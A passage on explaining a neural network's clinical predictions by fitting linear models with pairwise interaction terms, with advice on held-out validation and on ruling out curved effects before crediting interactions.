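The analyst can then fit the expanded linear model to the network's logits to see whether the network has learned these interactions. If it has, the unexplained variance will fall. In the toy example, adding $HK$ reduces it from 44% to zero. Fitting the expanded model to the patients' outcomes instead shows whether the interactions are real and useful. The analyst should choose the pairs on one set of patients and measure the improvement on another, because some of the many thousands of candidate pairs will seem to help by chance.

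Before attributing any gain to interactions, the analyst should add curved effects for age and laboratory values to the baseline, much as the study of stock returns tested curved effects separately. Two correlated inputs with curved effects can make their product look useful even if they do not interact. If the expanded baseline matches the network's accuracy, pairwise interactions are enough to explain the original gap. If it still falls short, the network may be using timing, repeated events or combinations of three or more codes. The analyst can test each of these by adding features.
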